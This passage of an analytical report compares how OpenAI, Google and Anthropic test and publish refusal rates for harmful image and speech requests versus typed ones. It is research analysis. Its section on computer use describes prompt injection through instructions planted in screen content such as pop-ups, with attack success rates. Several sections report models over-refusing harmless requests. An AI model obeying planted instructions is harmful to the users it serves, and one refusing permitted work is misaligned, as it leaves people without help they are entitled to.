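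The early model broke the speaker-identification rule in about one case in six, and OpenAI relied on dedicated training to lower that rate. Refusals may carry over from text to speech only for harms covered by text training, and a harm that exists only in sound needs its own training.

### Red teaming in four phases

More than 100 outside red teamers tested GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024. They spoke 45 languages between them and came from 29 countries. The work went through four phases:

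- In the first, 10 people tested an early version with single exchanges of audio and text.
- In the second, 30 people tested a version with early safeguards, which also accepted images, and held longer conversations with it.
- In the third, 65 people tested candidate models with improved safeguards.
- In the fourth, 65 people used the near-final models through the iPhone app, in real-time conversation.

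The last phase came closest to ordinary use because it involved real voices and the deployed interface. It could have provided the evidence missing from the synthetic tests, but OpenAI published no success rates from it. OpenAI used the findings to design several of its quantitative tests and replayed some of the red teamers' material in different voices to check the safeguards.

OpenAI reported that red teamers got the model to repeat false statements aloud and to produce conspiracy theories. OpenAI already knew of this weakness in text, but some testers worried that false claims would be more persuasive when spoken, especially if a user told the model to sound emotional.

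Most of the other risk assessments in the card did not involve speech. OpenAI used text to test whether GPT-4o could help with cyberattacks, create biological threats or act autonomously, and used audio only to test persuasion. METR examined the model's autonomy, and Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, examined whether it could scheme. Neither tested whether GPT-4o refuses spoken requests.

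### OpenAI's voice tests since 2024

In a 2025 addendum to its GPT-5 card, OpenAI introduced tests for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, and for conversations about mental health. The addendum compared two versions of GPT-5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI added both topics to its voice tests the following year.

OpenAI's announcements of voice models for developers have been less informative about refusals. The safety section of *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), which introduced GPT-Realtime-2 in May, describes classifiers that can halt a conversation but gives no scores.

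The most detailed later source is OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), published in July for the models that succeeded Advanced Voice Mode. OpenAI tested these models on recordings from users who had agreed to share their conversations, and on synthetic speech. It wrote the synthetic prompts from its safety policies to cover difficult cases, where the GPT-4o test had reused old typed prompts. The table gives the safety scores for the full-size models:

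| | Advanced Voice Mode, user recordings | GPT-Live-1, user recordings | Advanced Voice Mode, synthetic | GPT-Live-1, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
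| Hate | not tested | not tested | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | not tested | not tested | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The lower scores for Advanced Voice Mode don't show that the 2024 figures of 0.93 or 1.0 were wrong. OpenAI built the user-recording test around cases that Advanced Voice Mode handled badly, and aimed the synthetic test at its models' weak points. Building a test around the older model's failures also favours the new model, which would probably score higher even if the two were equally able. The improvement on illicit behaviour, from 0.74 to 0.97, is probably partly real, but its size is a poor guide to the difference in everyday use.

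The card also doesn't make clear whether the new models received audio or transcripts in the test on user recordings. OpenAI writes that it transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and then evaluated it. The transcript may have been only for the grader, but if the model answered it, the test left out noise, tone and everything else that distinguishes speech from typing.

The scores also include help from other models, because OpenAI let GPT-Live-1 pass harder requests to them during testing, as it does in ChatGPT, so a safe answer may reflect another model's safety training. In September 2026 OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers, who can pair it with models and tools for their own products. The July scores may not apply to those combinations.

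OpenAI now warns more directly than it did in 2024 that good results on synthetic prompts "may not translate to production behavior". It explains that real conversations are longer and more ambiguous, and that some users are persistent. The emotional reliance scores may reflect this, since GPT-Live-1 scored 0.91 on synthetic speech and 0.82 on recordings. However, the two tests used different prompts, and for mental health the model scored higher on the recordings.

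The new card is less useful than the GPT-4o card for measuring a refusal gap because it omits two sets of results that the earlier card included. It has no results for typed requests, so readers can't compare speech with text. It also has no scores for harmless requests, so greater caution could explain some of the improvement. OpenAI has since listed a card for GPT-Live-1.1 on its *Deployment safety* page.

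OpenAI returned to the weakness it had noticed in 2024. Its red teamers tried distorted audio on the GPT-Live models, with the system-level safeguards switched off to test the models' own training. They began before the models had any safety training and completed two more rounds as OpenAI added safeguards. OpenAI concluded that its mitigations for the problems they found were robust, but it published no figures on how often the models refused when the audio was distorted.

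## Google on Gemini: images need their own safety training and remain the weaker input

Google reported two findings about images that have no equivalent in OpenAI's system cards. In its Gemini 1.0 report of December 2023, Google wrote that safety training on text-only requests had been "ineffective" for harmful requests that combined text and images. In June 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 had a higher violation rate with images than with text, video or audio. Google gave no violation rates for either finding. The image figures it did publish are changes from one model to the next.

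### Text safety data that failed for images

Google's safety training for Gemini 1.0 started from about 20 types of harm, such as hate speech and ungrounded medical advice. For these, Google collected requests likely to draw a harmful answer from an unprotected model. Policy experts and engineers wrote some, language models generated others, and automated attacks on Gemini found more. Google then prepared good answers, partly by having a language model revise responses to follow Google's content policy, and trained Gemini to imitate those answers.

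Safety training on typed examples alone did not work for requests that included pictures. Google describes both the failure and its remedy in a single sentence. The remedy was to make separate sets of safety examples that combined text and images. OpenAI had made similar examples for GPT-4V, but did not say whether typed examples alone would have been enough.

"Ineffective" could mean that the typed examples had no measurable effect on image requests, or that the effect was too small to rely on. Google's statement covers only the stage of training in which the model learns to imitate good answers, so reinforcement learning on typed requests might have carried over better. The statement also concerns requests that mix text and images, where the harm may depend on both. Training on typed requests probably carries over more easily to a screenshot of a typed question.

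Google's finding is consistent with OpenAI's claim that GPT-4o's refusals carried over from text to speech, because a spoken request contains the same words as the typed one, while a photograph may contain none of them. The finding does show that joint training, which Gemini had from the start, was not enough by itself to make typed safety examples work for images.

Google also came close to measuring whether training on images erodes safety on typed requests. It fine-tuned one version of Gemini Pro on text and images and an equivalent version on text alone, then compared the quality of their answers on text-only tasks. On a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, where zero means equal quality, the version trained with images scored 0.01, with a margin of error of 0.01, so the image examples had not made its answers noticeably worse.

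Comparing the same two models could also have shown whether image training weakens refusals of typed requests, because the models differed only in that training. Google reported this comparison for general quality but not for safety.

### How Google tested images in Gemini 1.0

Google started its image tests from pictures, whereas OpenAI made its first ones by converting typed prompts. Google asked experienced content moderators to find images and write questions about them that might draw a harmful answer. It preferred this to generating images because generated ones might not capture the variety of pictures that users upload. People then graded Gemini's answers.

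This test is closer to real use than OpenAI's image synonyms, but its prompts have no typed originals, so it cannot compare the same requests as images and as text. Google created its text prompts differently, using a language model to expand on examples that human testers had checked, in 12 languages.

Google ran its content safety tests on the model alone, without the filters that protect users of a finished product. A good result would therefore have reflected the model's own training, unlike OpenAI's 100% refusal rate for screenshots.

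In the first round, Gemini sometimes broke policy when it described harmful images. After adding safety training for images, Google saw "notable improvements" in its latest Pro and Ultra models, the two larger sizes of Gemini 1.0. Google published no violation rates from before or after the training.

For video, Google drew its prompts from an internal group of more than 1,000 employees from 39 countries. The model performed worst on hate and dangerous content. Google traced some of the bad answers to the model describing things that were not in the video, which is a failure of perception as much as of refusal.

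Google's assessment of Gemini 1.0's likely benefits and risks covers text, images and video, but not audio, which the model could also take in directly. The content safety tests cover the same three inputs. Google released the model without reporting whether it refused harmful spoken requests.

### Gemini 2.5: better with text, worse with images

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the 2.0 and 2.5 models, gives the change in policy violations for both text and images, relative to a Gemini 1.5 model of similar size. Negative numbers are improvements. Flash and Flash-Lite are smaller and cheaper than Pro.

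| | 2.0 Flash-Lite against 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash against 1.5 Flash | 2.5 Flash against 1.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro against 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, English text | −14.3% | −12.7% | −8.2% | −0.9% |
| Violations, other languages | −7.3% | −7.8% | +1.1% | −3.5% |
| Violations, images with text answers | +4.6% | +5.2% | +6.4% | +1.8% |
| Helpfulness and instruction following | −19.7% | −13.2% | +13.6% | +14.8% |

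In all four comparisons, violations fell for English text and rose for images. Google applies the same safety policies to every kind of input, so looser rules for images do not explain the difference.

People graded Gemini 1.0's image answers in 2023, but Google's 2025 model cards describe the image test as automated. An automated grader can misjudge an answer, and Google cites this possibility when it explains the increases.

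Nine days after the date on the report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) gave larger increases. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, compared two versions of 2.5 Flash with 2.0 Flash:

| | Preview version, April 2025 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Violations, text | +4.1% | +8.7% |
| Violations, images | +9.6% | +12.9% |
| Instruction following | +30.1% | +33.5% |

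Violations rose for both kinds of input, and by more for images. The final version was worse than the preview on both tests.

### Why the changes don't give the size of the gap

The +12.9% compares Gemini 2.5 Flash's image violations with those of 2.0 Flash, not with its own text violations. To find the gap between images and text, a reader also needs 2.0 Flash's violation rates for both.

If the figures are percentage points, the gap follows a simple rule:

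new gap = old gap + (change for images − change for text)

For 2.5 Flash in the technical report, the term in brackets is 6.4 − (−8.2) = 14.6 points. Safety on image inputs worsened by that much relative to the other input, but the earlier gap between them is unknown. The starting rates below are invented, and combining them with Google's published changes leads to opposite conclusions.

| Invented rates for 1.5 Flash | How the changes are read | 2.5 Flash, text | 2.5 Flash, images | Result |
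|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 30%, images 10% | Percentage points | 21.8% | 16.4% | Images safer by 5.4 points |
| Text 20%, images 20% | Percentage points | 11.8% | 26.4% | Images less safe by 14.6 points |
| Text 20%, images 20% | Relative changes | 18.4% | 21.3% | Images less safe by 2.9 points |

A second problem, shown in the last row, is that the technical report does not specify whether a fall of 8.2% is in percentage points or a proportion of the starting rate. From a rate of 20%, the first would leave 11.8% and the second 18.4%. The model cards describe their scores as "absolute percentage" changes, which most naturally means percentage points, and Google's cards from the summer of 2026 use the abbreviation "pp".

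If the Flash card's figures are percentage points, they imply minimum violation rates. A rate cannot be below zero, so increases of 12.9 points for images and 8.7 points for text mean the model's rates must now be at least 12.9% and 8.7%. These minimums don't apply to ordinary use, because the prompts were meant to provoke violations and the automated grader made mistakes. They also don't establish a 4.2-point gap between images and text, because the true rates could be well above the minimums, and by different amounts.

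Google published absolute rates for a different test in the same report, automated red teaming, in which other Gemini models searched for prompts that would make the target model misbehave. In that test, 24.3% of the results for 2.5 Pro broke the policy on dangerous content, down from 43.5% for 1.5 Pro. Google did not break these rates down by type of input. The AI Agent Index, an outside catalogue of AI systems, also notes that Google gave no absolute numbers for its policy tests of 2.5 Pro.

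### Why the report and the card don't match

Readers should be able to check the Flash card against the technical report, which compares both 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash with 1.5 Flash. Subtracting the 2.0 result from the 2.5 result should give the change between them.

For text, the subtraction gives −8.2 − (−12.7) = +4.5, but the card lists +8.7. For images, it gives 6.4 − 5.2 = +1.2, but the card lists +12.9, which is more than ten times as large.

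A difference in units can't explain this mismatch. If the report's percentages are relative changes and the card's are percentage points, the increase from 2.0 to 2.5 Flash would be 4.5% of the 1.5 Flash rate for text and 1.2% of it for images. That is at most 4.5 and 1.2 points, even if 1.5 Flash broke policy on every prompt. If all the figures are relative changes, dividing instead of subtracting gives increases of about 5.2% for text (0.918 / 0.873) and 1.1% for images (1.064 / 1.052), which also don't match the card.

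The two documents must therefore describe different versions of the models, different tests, or both. The report's text result is close to the card's figure for the preview version, +4.1%. But neither version in the card has an image result close to +1.2%, so a change in the prompts or the grader seems more likely. Google DeepMind said it had computed the card's results with improved evaluations and warned against comparing them with earlier cards, but it did not mention the technical report.

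Google DeepMind reported both a fall and a rise in image violations for 2.5 Pro relative to 1.5 Pro. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated in May, compared two early versions of 2.5 Pro with 1.5 Pro. For the later version, violations fell by 8.6% with text and 2.8% with images, and Google DeepMind described a decrease "across modalities and languages". A month later, the technical report also compared 2.5 Pro with 1.5 Pro, but reported a 1.8% rise in image violations.

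The model itself may have changed in that month. In the technical report, Google marks the two text tests as recently updated, but not the image test. In the May card, Google DeepMind listed over-refusal as one of the main safety limitations of 2.5 Pro, and by June the model's gain in instruction following over 1.5 Pro had grown from 10.9% to 14.8%. A model trained to refuse less could well break policy more often with images. But a change in the test could produce the same figures, and Google published nothing that would distinguish the two explanations.

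### The held-out tests

Google's best evidence that images are the weaker input comes from separate tests it calls assurance evaluations. A group outside the development team runs them before release to inform the launch decision. The developers learn the general findings but never see the prompts, so they cannot train the model specifically to pass them.

The group tested 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash with text, images, video and audio. Google found that images had "a relatively higher violation rate, though the overall violation rates remained low". The tables show changes from Gemini 1.5, but this finding compares violation rates across inputs directly, so it points to a gap between images and the other inputs whatever Gemini 1.5's rates were.

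Google did not publish the rates, so the gap could be a fraction of a percentage point or many points. It is also unclear whether the prompts for each input were equally hard. Google said in its Gemini 1.0 report that it standardised these tests separately for each kind of input, which suggests separate sets of prompts.

The held-out tests also suggest less worsening between models than the development tests do. Google reported that the 2.5 models had lower violation rates than the 1.5 and 2.0 families "in most modalities". It did not name the exceptions, but images are an obvious candidate because their figures rose in the development tests. Google DeepMind described the held-out results for 2.5 Flash as similar to those for 2.0 Flash, although its development tests showed a 12.9% increase between the two models. Either much of that increase came from the automated test, or Google DeepMind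 counts fairly large differences as "similar".

The same group examined ungrounded inferences, the guesses about people in pictures that OpenAI had trained GPT-4V to refuse. The Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models made fewer of them than Gemini 1.5, but tended to make more about people with lighter skin than about people with darker skin. Google had found no consistent pattern of this kind in 2023.

### Google's explanation for the increases

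Google attributed the higher violation scores partly to a deliberate change in training. It said the Gemini 2.0 models were much safer than the 1.5 models but refused too many harmless requests. It trained the 2.5 models to be more helpful and expected that refusing less often would affect their automated safety scores.

The text results fit this well. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost some of 2.0 Flash's safety gain but was much more useful. English text violations fell by 12.7% in 2.0 Flash and by 8.2% in 2.5 Flash, while instruction following went from 13.2% below the 1.5 level to 13.6% above it.

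This explanation fits the image results less well, because image violations had already risen in the 2.0 models. 2.0 Flash-Lite was the most prone to refuse of the four, with instruction following down 19.7%, yet it had 4.6% more image violations than 1.5 Flash. Nearly all of the increase that the technical report gives for 2.5 Flash was already present in 2.0 Flash, before Google set out to reduce refusals. The caution Google trained into the 2.0 models apparently did not extend to images.

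Better image understanding can raise a violation rate by itself, and it may be part of the reason here. 2.5 Flash scored 79.7% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, while 2.0 Flash scored 71.7%. Google does not offer this explanation, and it can't be tested with the published results.

Google also had people review the answers that the automated grader flagged. They concluded that the losses were "overwhelmingly either a) false positives or b) not egregious". The remaining problems involved explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly in creative work such as historical fiction.

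Google did not say how many of the flagged answers were false positives and how many were minor violations. The increase in image violations may be largely a measurement error if most were false positives, but if most were real, the model did break policy more often with images, though in minor ways. Google also did not report the review's results separately for text and images.

False positives can explain an increase only if they became more common with the newer model. The same grader presumably flagged some of the older model's answers by mistake too, and a constant number of mistakes would not affect the difference between the models. The grader might plausibly make more mistakes with newer models, for example because they discuss a sensitive picture at length where an older model would have refused. Google would have had to review the older model's flagged answers as well to confirm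 this.

The review is still useful evidence about severity. Google found no increase in violations outside the sexual and hateful material, and an increase limited to suggestive fiction is much less worrying than one that includes instructions for weapons. The finding is also consistent with a refusal gap, since a model may reliably refuse the worst image requests and still be less strict with the rest.

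### The image figures from Gemini 3 to Gemini 4

Google kept an image row in the safety tables of its later model cards. In the Pro line, text and image safety results diverged most in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025). Text violations fell by 10.4% from 2.5 Pro, while image violations rose by 3.1%.

Google DeepMind labelled the image increase "non-egregious" and wrote that the model outperformed 2.5 Pro on safety overall. Greater willingness to answer probably did not cause the increase this time. The card's score for unjustified refusals changed by +3.7% and has the same "non-egregious" label, which suggests that the model refused more acceptable requests. If so, Gemini 3 Pro had become more cautious in general and worse with images, as the 2.0 models had.

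A month later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reported improvements for both inputs. The table shows how the figures changed over time, comparing each model only with the one named beside it.

| Model | Compared with | Card published | Text violations | Image violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.5 Pro | November 2025 | −10.4% | +3.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.5 Flash | December 2025 | −3.1% | −2.3% |
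| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | August 2026 | +1.17 points | no change |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7 Flash | September 2026 | −0.4 points | 0.0 points |

Adding these changes up would be misleading, because Google DeepMind revises its tests between model cards and warns each time that the new results are not directly comparable with the old. Subtracting the 2.3% fall in Gemini 3 Flash from the 12.9% rise in 2.5 Flash, for instance, would not give a reliable net change.

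Comparing each model with a recent predecessor also makes a slow decline hard to see, because a model could get slightly worse with every release and each card would report only a small change. The zeros for 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), mean that images were no worse than in the model before, which may not have been good. Google's verbal summaries don't help much either. In the 3.8 Flash card, Google DeepMind wrote that safety in languages other than English had "regressed slightly", and the table shows an increase of 5.4 points.

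The direction of the 2025 figures is more informative than their size. The technical report and the four model cards from that year contain ten comparisons with both a text and an image figure. In all ten, image safety improved less than text safety, deteriorated more, or deteriorated while text safety improved. The ten results are not independent, because several involve the same models. Text may also have had more room to improve if its violation rate started higher. That could explain why image scores improved less, but not why image violations rose in seven of the ten comparisons. By the second half of 2026, image and text results had stopped diverging, at least between one Flash model and the next.

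Gemini 4 Argon, Google's most capable public model of late 2026, has a much longer safety document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It covers training, safeguards during use and monitoring after launch, then assesses at length whether the model could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. These risks are graver than suggestive fiction, but assessing them is a different task from comparing refusals of the same request in text and in a picture.

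The safety tables for 2.5 Flash, 3 Pro, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash have no rows for speech or video, although all four models accept both. Google has begun to publish separate model cards for audio models. Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, includes one for Gemini 3.1 Flash Audio from April 2026 and one for the Gemini 3.8 audio models from September.

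## Anthropic on Claude: what its reports say about image inputs

In March 2024, Anthropic published a safety score for image requests and the number of prompts behind it. OpenAI had given no prompt count for GPT-4V, and Google had given no violation rate for images in Gemini 1.0. *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the model card for the first Claude models with vision, reports that Claude 3 Opus, the most capable model, responded harmlessly to 370 of 378 prompts combining images and text (97.9%). The mid-range Claude 3 Sonnet responded harmlessly to 375 (99.2%).

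Anthropic did not also test the same requests as typed text, so the scores do not measure the difference in refusal rates between image and text inputs. It updated the models twice later that year and reported no new figures for image inputs either time.

### How Anthropic tested Claude 3 with images

Anthropic's Trust & Safety team held multi-turn conversations with the models, using images and text on sensitive or harmful topics, including child safety, dangerous weapons and technology, hate speech, violent extremism, fraud and illegal substances. In the examples Anthropic published, which concern scams and political misinformation, both models politely refused.

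Each response received a pass or fail for harmlessness, based on whether it complied with Anthropic's policies and the written principles used in Claude's training. It received a separate pass or fail for desirability, which required the model to describe the prompt accurately and respond thoroughly. Separate grades are sensible because a model can misread a picture and give a safe answer by accident. However, the text of the card gives percentages only for harmlessness, and those may include some safe answers that resulted from misreadings.

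Anthropic reported that the models sometimes misidentified what was in an image and sometimes failed to recognize or acknowledge that an image was harmful, especially when the accompanying text seemed innocuous. OpenAI had reported similar failures with hate symbols in GPT-4V.

Anthropic classed these failures as "harmless but still undesirable", so they are separate from the eight harmful responses from Opus and the three from Sonnet. The card does not describe those eleven responses, which could have been mild or serious. Anthropic said it was using the undesirable responses to improve its models, but it did not describe any safety training specific to images, such as OpenAI's image synonyms or Google's mixed examples of text and pictures.

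### How much the two scores can support

With 378 prompts, chance alone makes the violation rates fairly uncertain. The standard 95% confidence interval is about 0.9% to 4.1% for Opus and 0.2% to 2.3% for Sonnet. The scores also don't establish that Sonnet was safer. The pattern most favourable to Sonnet would be if Opus failed on the same three prompts and on five more. But if two equally safe models differed on five prompts, all five failures would belong to the same model about 6% of the time.

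Sonnet may also have scored well partly because it was more cautious. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, from June 2024, includes results for the older Claude 3 models on XSTest, a set of typed prompts, about 200 of them harmless. Sonnet wrongly refused 36.6% of the harmless prompts and Opus 8.3%. On harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, Opus refused more often than Sonnet, at 11.9% to 8.8%. The Claude 3 card gives no refusal rate for harmless requests with images, so readers can't tell whether caution contributed to Sonnet's score.

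The WildChat results are not directly comparable with the image scores, because the prompts and the measures differ. Opus refused 92.0% of the typed prompts labelled toxic, and Sonnet refused 93.6%. The image scores are about six points higher, but this does not show that images are safer, since a harmless answer need not be a refusal. Anthropic made this point in its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, where it explained why it had developed a new grading scheme.

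It is also unclear whether the image scores measure the model alone or the model with its safeguards. Anthropic ran classifiers on users' prompts in real time. When a classifier flagged a prompt, the system added an instruction telling Claude to respond more cautiously, and in severe cases it blocked the response. Anthropic did not say whether these safeguards were active during the image tests, or whether the classifiers could read images.

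### The rule against identifying people

In the Claude 3 model card, Anthropic wrote that the models "refuse to identify people in images". This takes up half a sentence in a list of limitations that also mentions their inability to search the web. Anthropic gave no reason for the rule and reported no test of it. OpenAI had published a refusal rate for GPT-4V under a similar rule, although such a test provides little evidence of whether refusals carry over from text to images.

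Anthropic's usage policy at the time prohibited surveillance and the use of Claude for law enforcement decisions, so preventing misuse of facial recognition is a plausible reason for the rule. The rule's scope is less clear, because the card refers to people in images rather than faces and does not specify whether Claude may name someone from a caption or a name badge. The card also gives no figure for how often the models wrongly declined to describe a person, a problem that blind users of GPT-4V had already encountered.

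### Image requests in the later cards

Anthropic wrote that one aim of its Claude 3 image test was to "establish a baseline for evaluating models over time". The later documents give little to compare with that baseline:

| Models | Date | Results for harmful requests with images |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | March 2024 | Separate scores: 97.9% for Opus, 99.2% for Sonnet |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No score; the refusal tests use typed prompts |
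| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | Red teaming with images, but no figures |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | No separate score in the harmlessness or child safety tests |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | A general harmlessness score, which may or may not include images |

In June 2024, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much better than Claude 3 Opus at understanding images, scoring 68.3% on the MMMU benchmark against 59.4% for Opus. Better vision could make violations more likely, as it may have done with Gemini, or help the model recognise harmful pictures. This was a good reason to repeat the image safety test, but the addendum discusses vision only as a capability.

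The October 2024 addendum, which Anthropic later added to the Claude 3 model card, mentions "rigorous multimodal red-team exercises" by its own staff and outside testers. Anthropic also tested the models across 14 policy areas in six languages and found overall harm rates similar to or slightly better than those of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On text prompts from WildChat, the upgraded Sonnet refused 89.2% of toxic prompts, down from 96.4%, and wrongly refused 5.3% of harmless ones, down from 11.0%. It is unknown whether its behaviour with images changed in the same way.

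The Claude 3.7 card describes a new way to grade whether a refusal was necessary. Anthropic had a different model write several answers that were as helpful as possible, and counted Claude's refusal as unnecessary if any of them was helpful without breaking policy. On prompts from outside the sets used in training, unnecessary refusals fell from 22.8% for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while violations rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. This scheme would suit image tests well because it would show whether a model was safer or only more reluctant to answer. Anthropic varied its other safety tests for Claude 3.7 by language, jailbreak method and system message, but did not list images among the variations.

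For Claude 4, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) gives harmlessness scores based on tens of thousands of prompts per model. Claude Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% of clearly harmful requests and Claude Sonnet 4 to 98.99%. The printed examples are all typed questions, and Anthropic did not say whether any prompts contained images. Claude Opus 4's score can't be compared with the 97.9% for Claude 3 Opus, because the newer test used simple single requests and the older one used whole conversations with images.

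### Screenshots as image inputs

Since October 2024, some Claude models have also been able to operate a computer. Claude looks at screenshots and chooses where to click and what to type, so it receives images throughout a task even if the user uploads none. Anthropic's cards contain more about this use than about photographs.

Anthropic tested how Claude 3.7 Sonnet responded to requests for harmful actions on a computer, including profiling and identifying people. The model was more willing than its predecessor to continue such exchanges, but Anthropic gave no rate. Anthropic had seen the same tendency in its general tests, so screenshots were probably not the cause. It reported similar results for Claude 4, again without a rate.

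The published figures for these two releases concern prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the model will read, such as a pop-up. Anthropic tested about 600 such scenarios. Claude Opus 4 avoided the attack in 71% of them without additional safeguards and in 89% with them. The results measure how easily text on a screen can redirect the model. They don't cover harmful requests from users, because the user in these scenarios is the victim.

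On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports how often its models refused 112 harmful computer tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and abuse at scale, without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, refused 82.6% of them, up from 58.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 79.5%. In a separate test of harmful coding requests, Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% and Opus 5.5 refused 81.0%. The similar rates are mildly reassuring, but the two tests use different tasks, and the user's request in a computer task is presumably typed rather than shown in an image.

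Comparing prompt injection results between settings is also inconclusive about whether images are a weakness. In one test on the Anthropic page, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Haiku 5.5 in 24.4% of cases when it worked through a graphical screen and in 0.2% when it was coding, which would fit a weakness with images. But in another test, with an automated attacker trained against earlier Claude models, 58% of attempts against Haiku 4.5 succeeded in coding and 19% in computer use.

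Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (2026) summarises harmlessness results by topic and by length of conversation. The model did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on single requests, mainly those about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. The summary does not separate requests with images from text-only ones.

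Anthropic lists the inputs of these Claude models as images and "text (including voice dictation)", which suggests that software transcribes speech before Claude receives it. If so, any difference in refusals between spoken and typed requests could come only from the transcription, as in ChatGPT's first voice mode.

### One policy for every kind of input

Anthropic's usage policy "applies to both image and text prompts", so it forbids requests for help with fraud in either form. Anthropic tested whether the Claude 3 models followed the policy with images, and relied on monitoring to catch some of what they missed. It could also suspend users who repeatedly broke the rules. Anthropic did not claim in the Claude 3 card that refusals learned from text carry over to images, so its position has to be inferred from how it organised these safeguards.

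This approach is useful for deciding whether to release a model, because a score for image requests directly addresses how often the model will cause harm with images. If that score is high enough, it matters less that typed requests score slightly higher. Monitoring also covers attacks that nobody thought to test.

But a policy shared across input types determines only what the model should refuse. Google applied the same policies to all of Gemini's inputs and still found more violations with images. A score for images alone also depends on how hard the prompts were, and a model could score 97.9% on easy prompts and still have a large weakness. Results on typed versions of the same 378 requests, where the content allowed it, would have let readers judge the difficulty.

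It would also help to know how much of Claude's safety comes from the model and how much from the filters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model and that Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. A tester with access to both might be able to find out, at least in those two fields, by sending them identical image requests and comparing the refusals.

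### What to make of a missing score

A missing image score is not evidence for or against a refusal gap in Claude. The October 2024 addendum shows that Anthropic sometimes tested image inputs without publishing the results, and a company might leave out a result because it was bad or because it was unremarkable.

A good overall harmlessness score is also weak evidence that a model handles images safely, even if the test included some images. Suppose 5% of the prompts contained images, and the model broke policy on 1% of typed requests and 10% of image requests. The overall violation rate would be 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%. The harmlessness score would then be 98.55%, compared with 99% if the model handled image requests as well as typed ones. That difference is smaller than the one between the scores of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

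## The critics' case: the published figures are too thin to check

Critics complain that outsiders can't check AI developers' safety reports, and Anthropic's missing image scores are one example. The critics mostly write about the reports as a whole, but their arguments also apply to image and speech inputs, because the evidence a company publishes on those is often only a row or two in a table.

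### Private test prompts

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much each disclosed about its main model. It found that most companies publish test results but often give "limited insight into evaluation methods". It counted a risk test as reproducible only if the developer had published the test's code and prompts. Only IBM met that standard, and its model accepts only text. Outsiders could not rerun the developer's own risk tests on any of the eight models that accepted images, which included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

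Readers could settle many of the doubts about OpenAI's image and speech scores if they could see the prompts, or at least knew how many there were.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has the same problem when it grades AI companies. It acknowledged in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

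Google defends secrecy as a way to make tests more trustworthy. Google DeepMind withholds the prompts of its assurance evaluations from its own developers "to prevent overfitting", which means tuning a model to a particular test. This is a good reason to keep the prompts private, but it doesn't justify withholding the number of prompts or the violation rate, because neither would help a developer tune a model to the test.

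The defence also covers only some of Google's tests. The image figures in its 2025 model cards come from development evaluations, which Google ran throughout training and did not describe as held out. For the held-out tests, which were best protected against overfitting, the cards contain no figures, only conclusions such as "low violation rates across modalities" for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A developer could answer much of this criticism by releasing prompts it no longer uses, or by letting an outside evaluator inspect the current ones in confidence. According to Wan and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks, but Google did not.

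### Changes with no starting level

Google tends to report only changes from an earlier model, as the AI Agent Index noted for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is harder to defend than keeping test prompts private. Google must have known the earlier model's violation rate to calculate the change, so it could have published that rate without extra testing or revealing anything about the prompts.

Companies may have commercial reasons for leaving it out. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish less about risks than about capabilities because reporting risks could expose them to lawsuits. Readers could also mistake a rate on deliberately provocative prompts for the rate in ordinary use, but OpenAI publishes its scores anyway, with a warning.

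The missing starting level matters most for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the largest increase in image violations. Google replied that its reviewers found almost only false positives and violations that were "not egregious". That addresses how serious the violations were, but not how common they were.

The review is also difficult to check because Google DeepMind did not define "egregious" in the card or print any of the flagged answers. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether a hateful speech written for a historical novel is a serious failure, and a few examples would have let them judge for themselves.

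On the held-out tests, 2.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash had similar results, but Google did not publish 2.0 Flash's result, so the comparison doesn't show whether either model did well.

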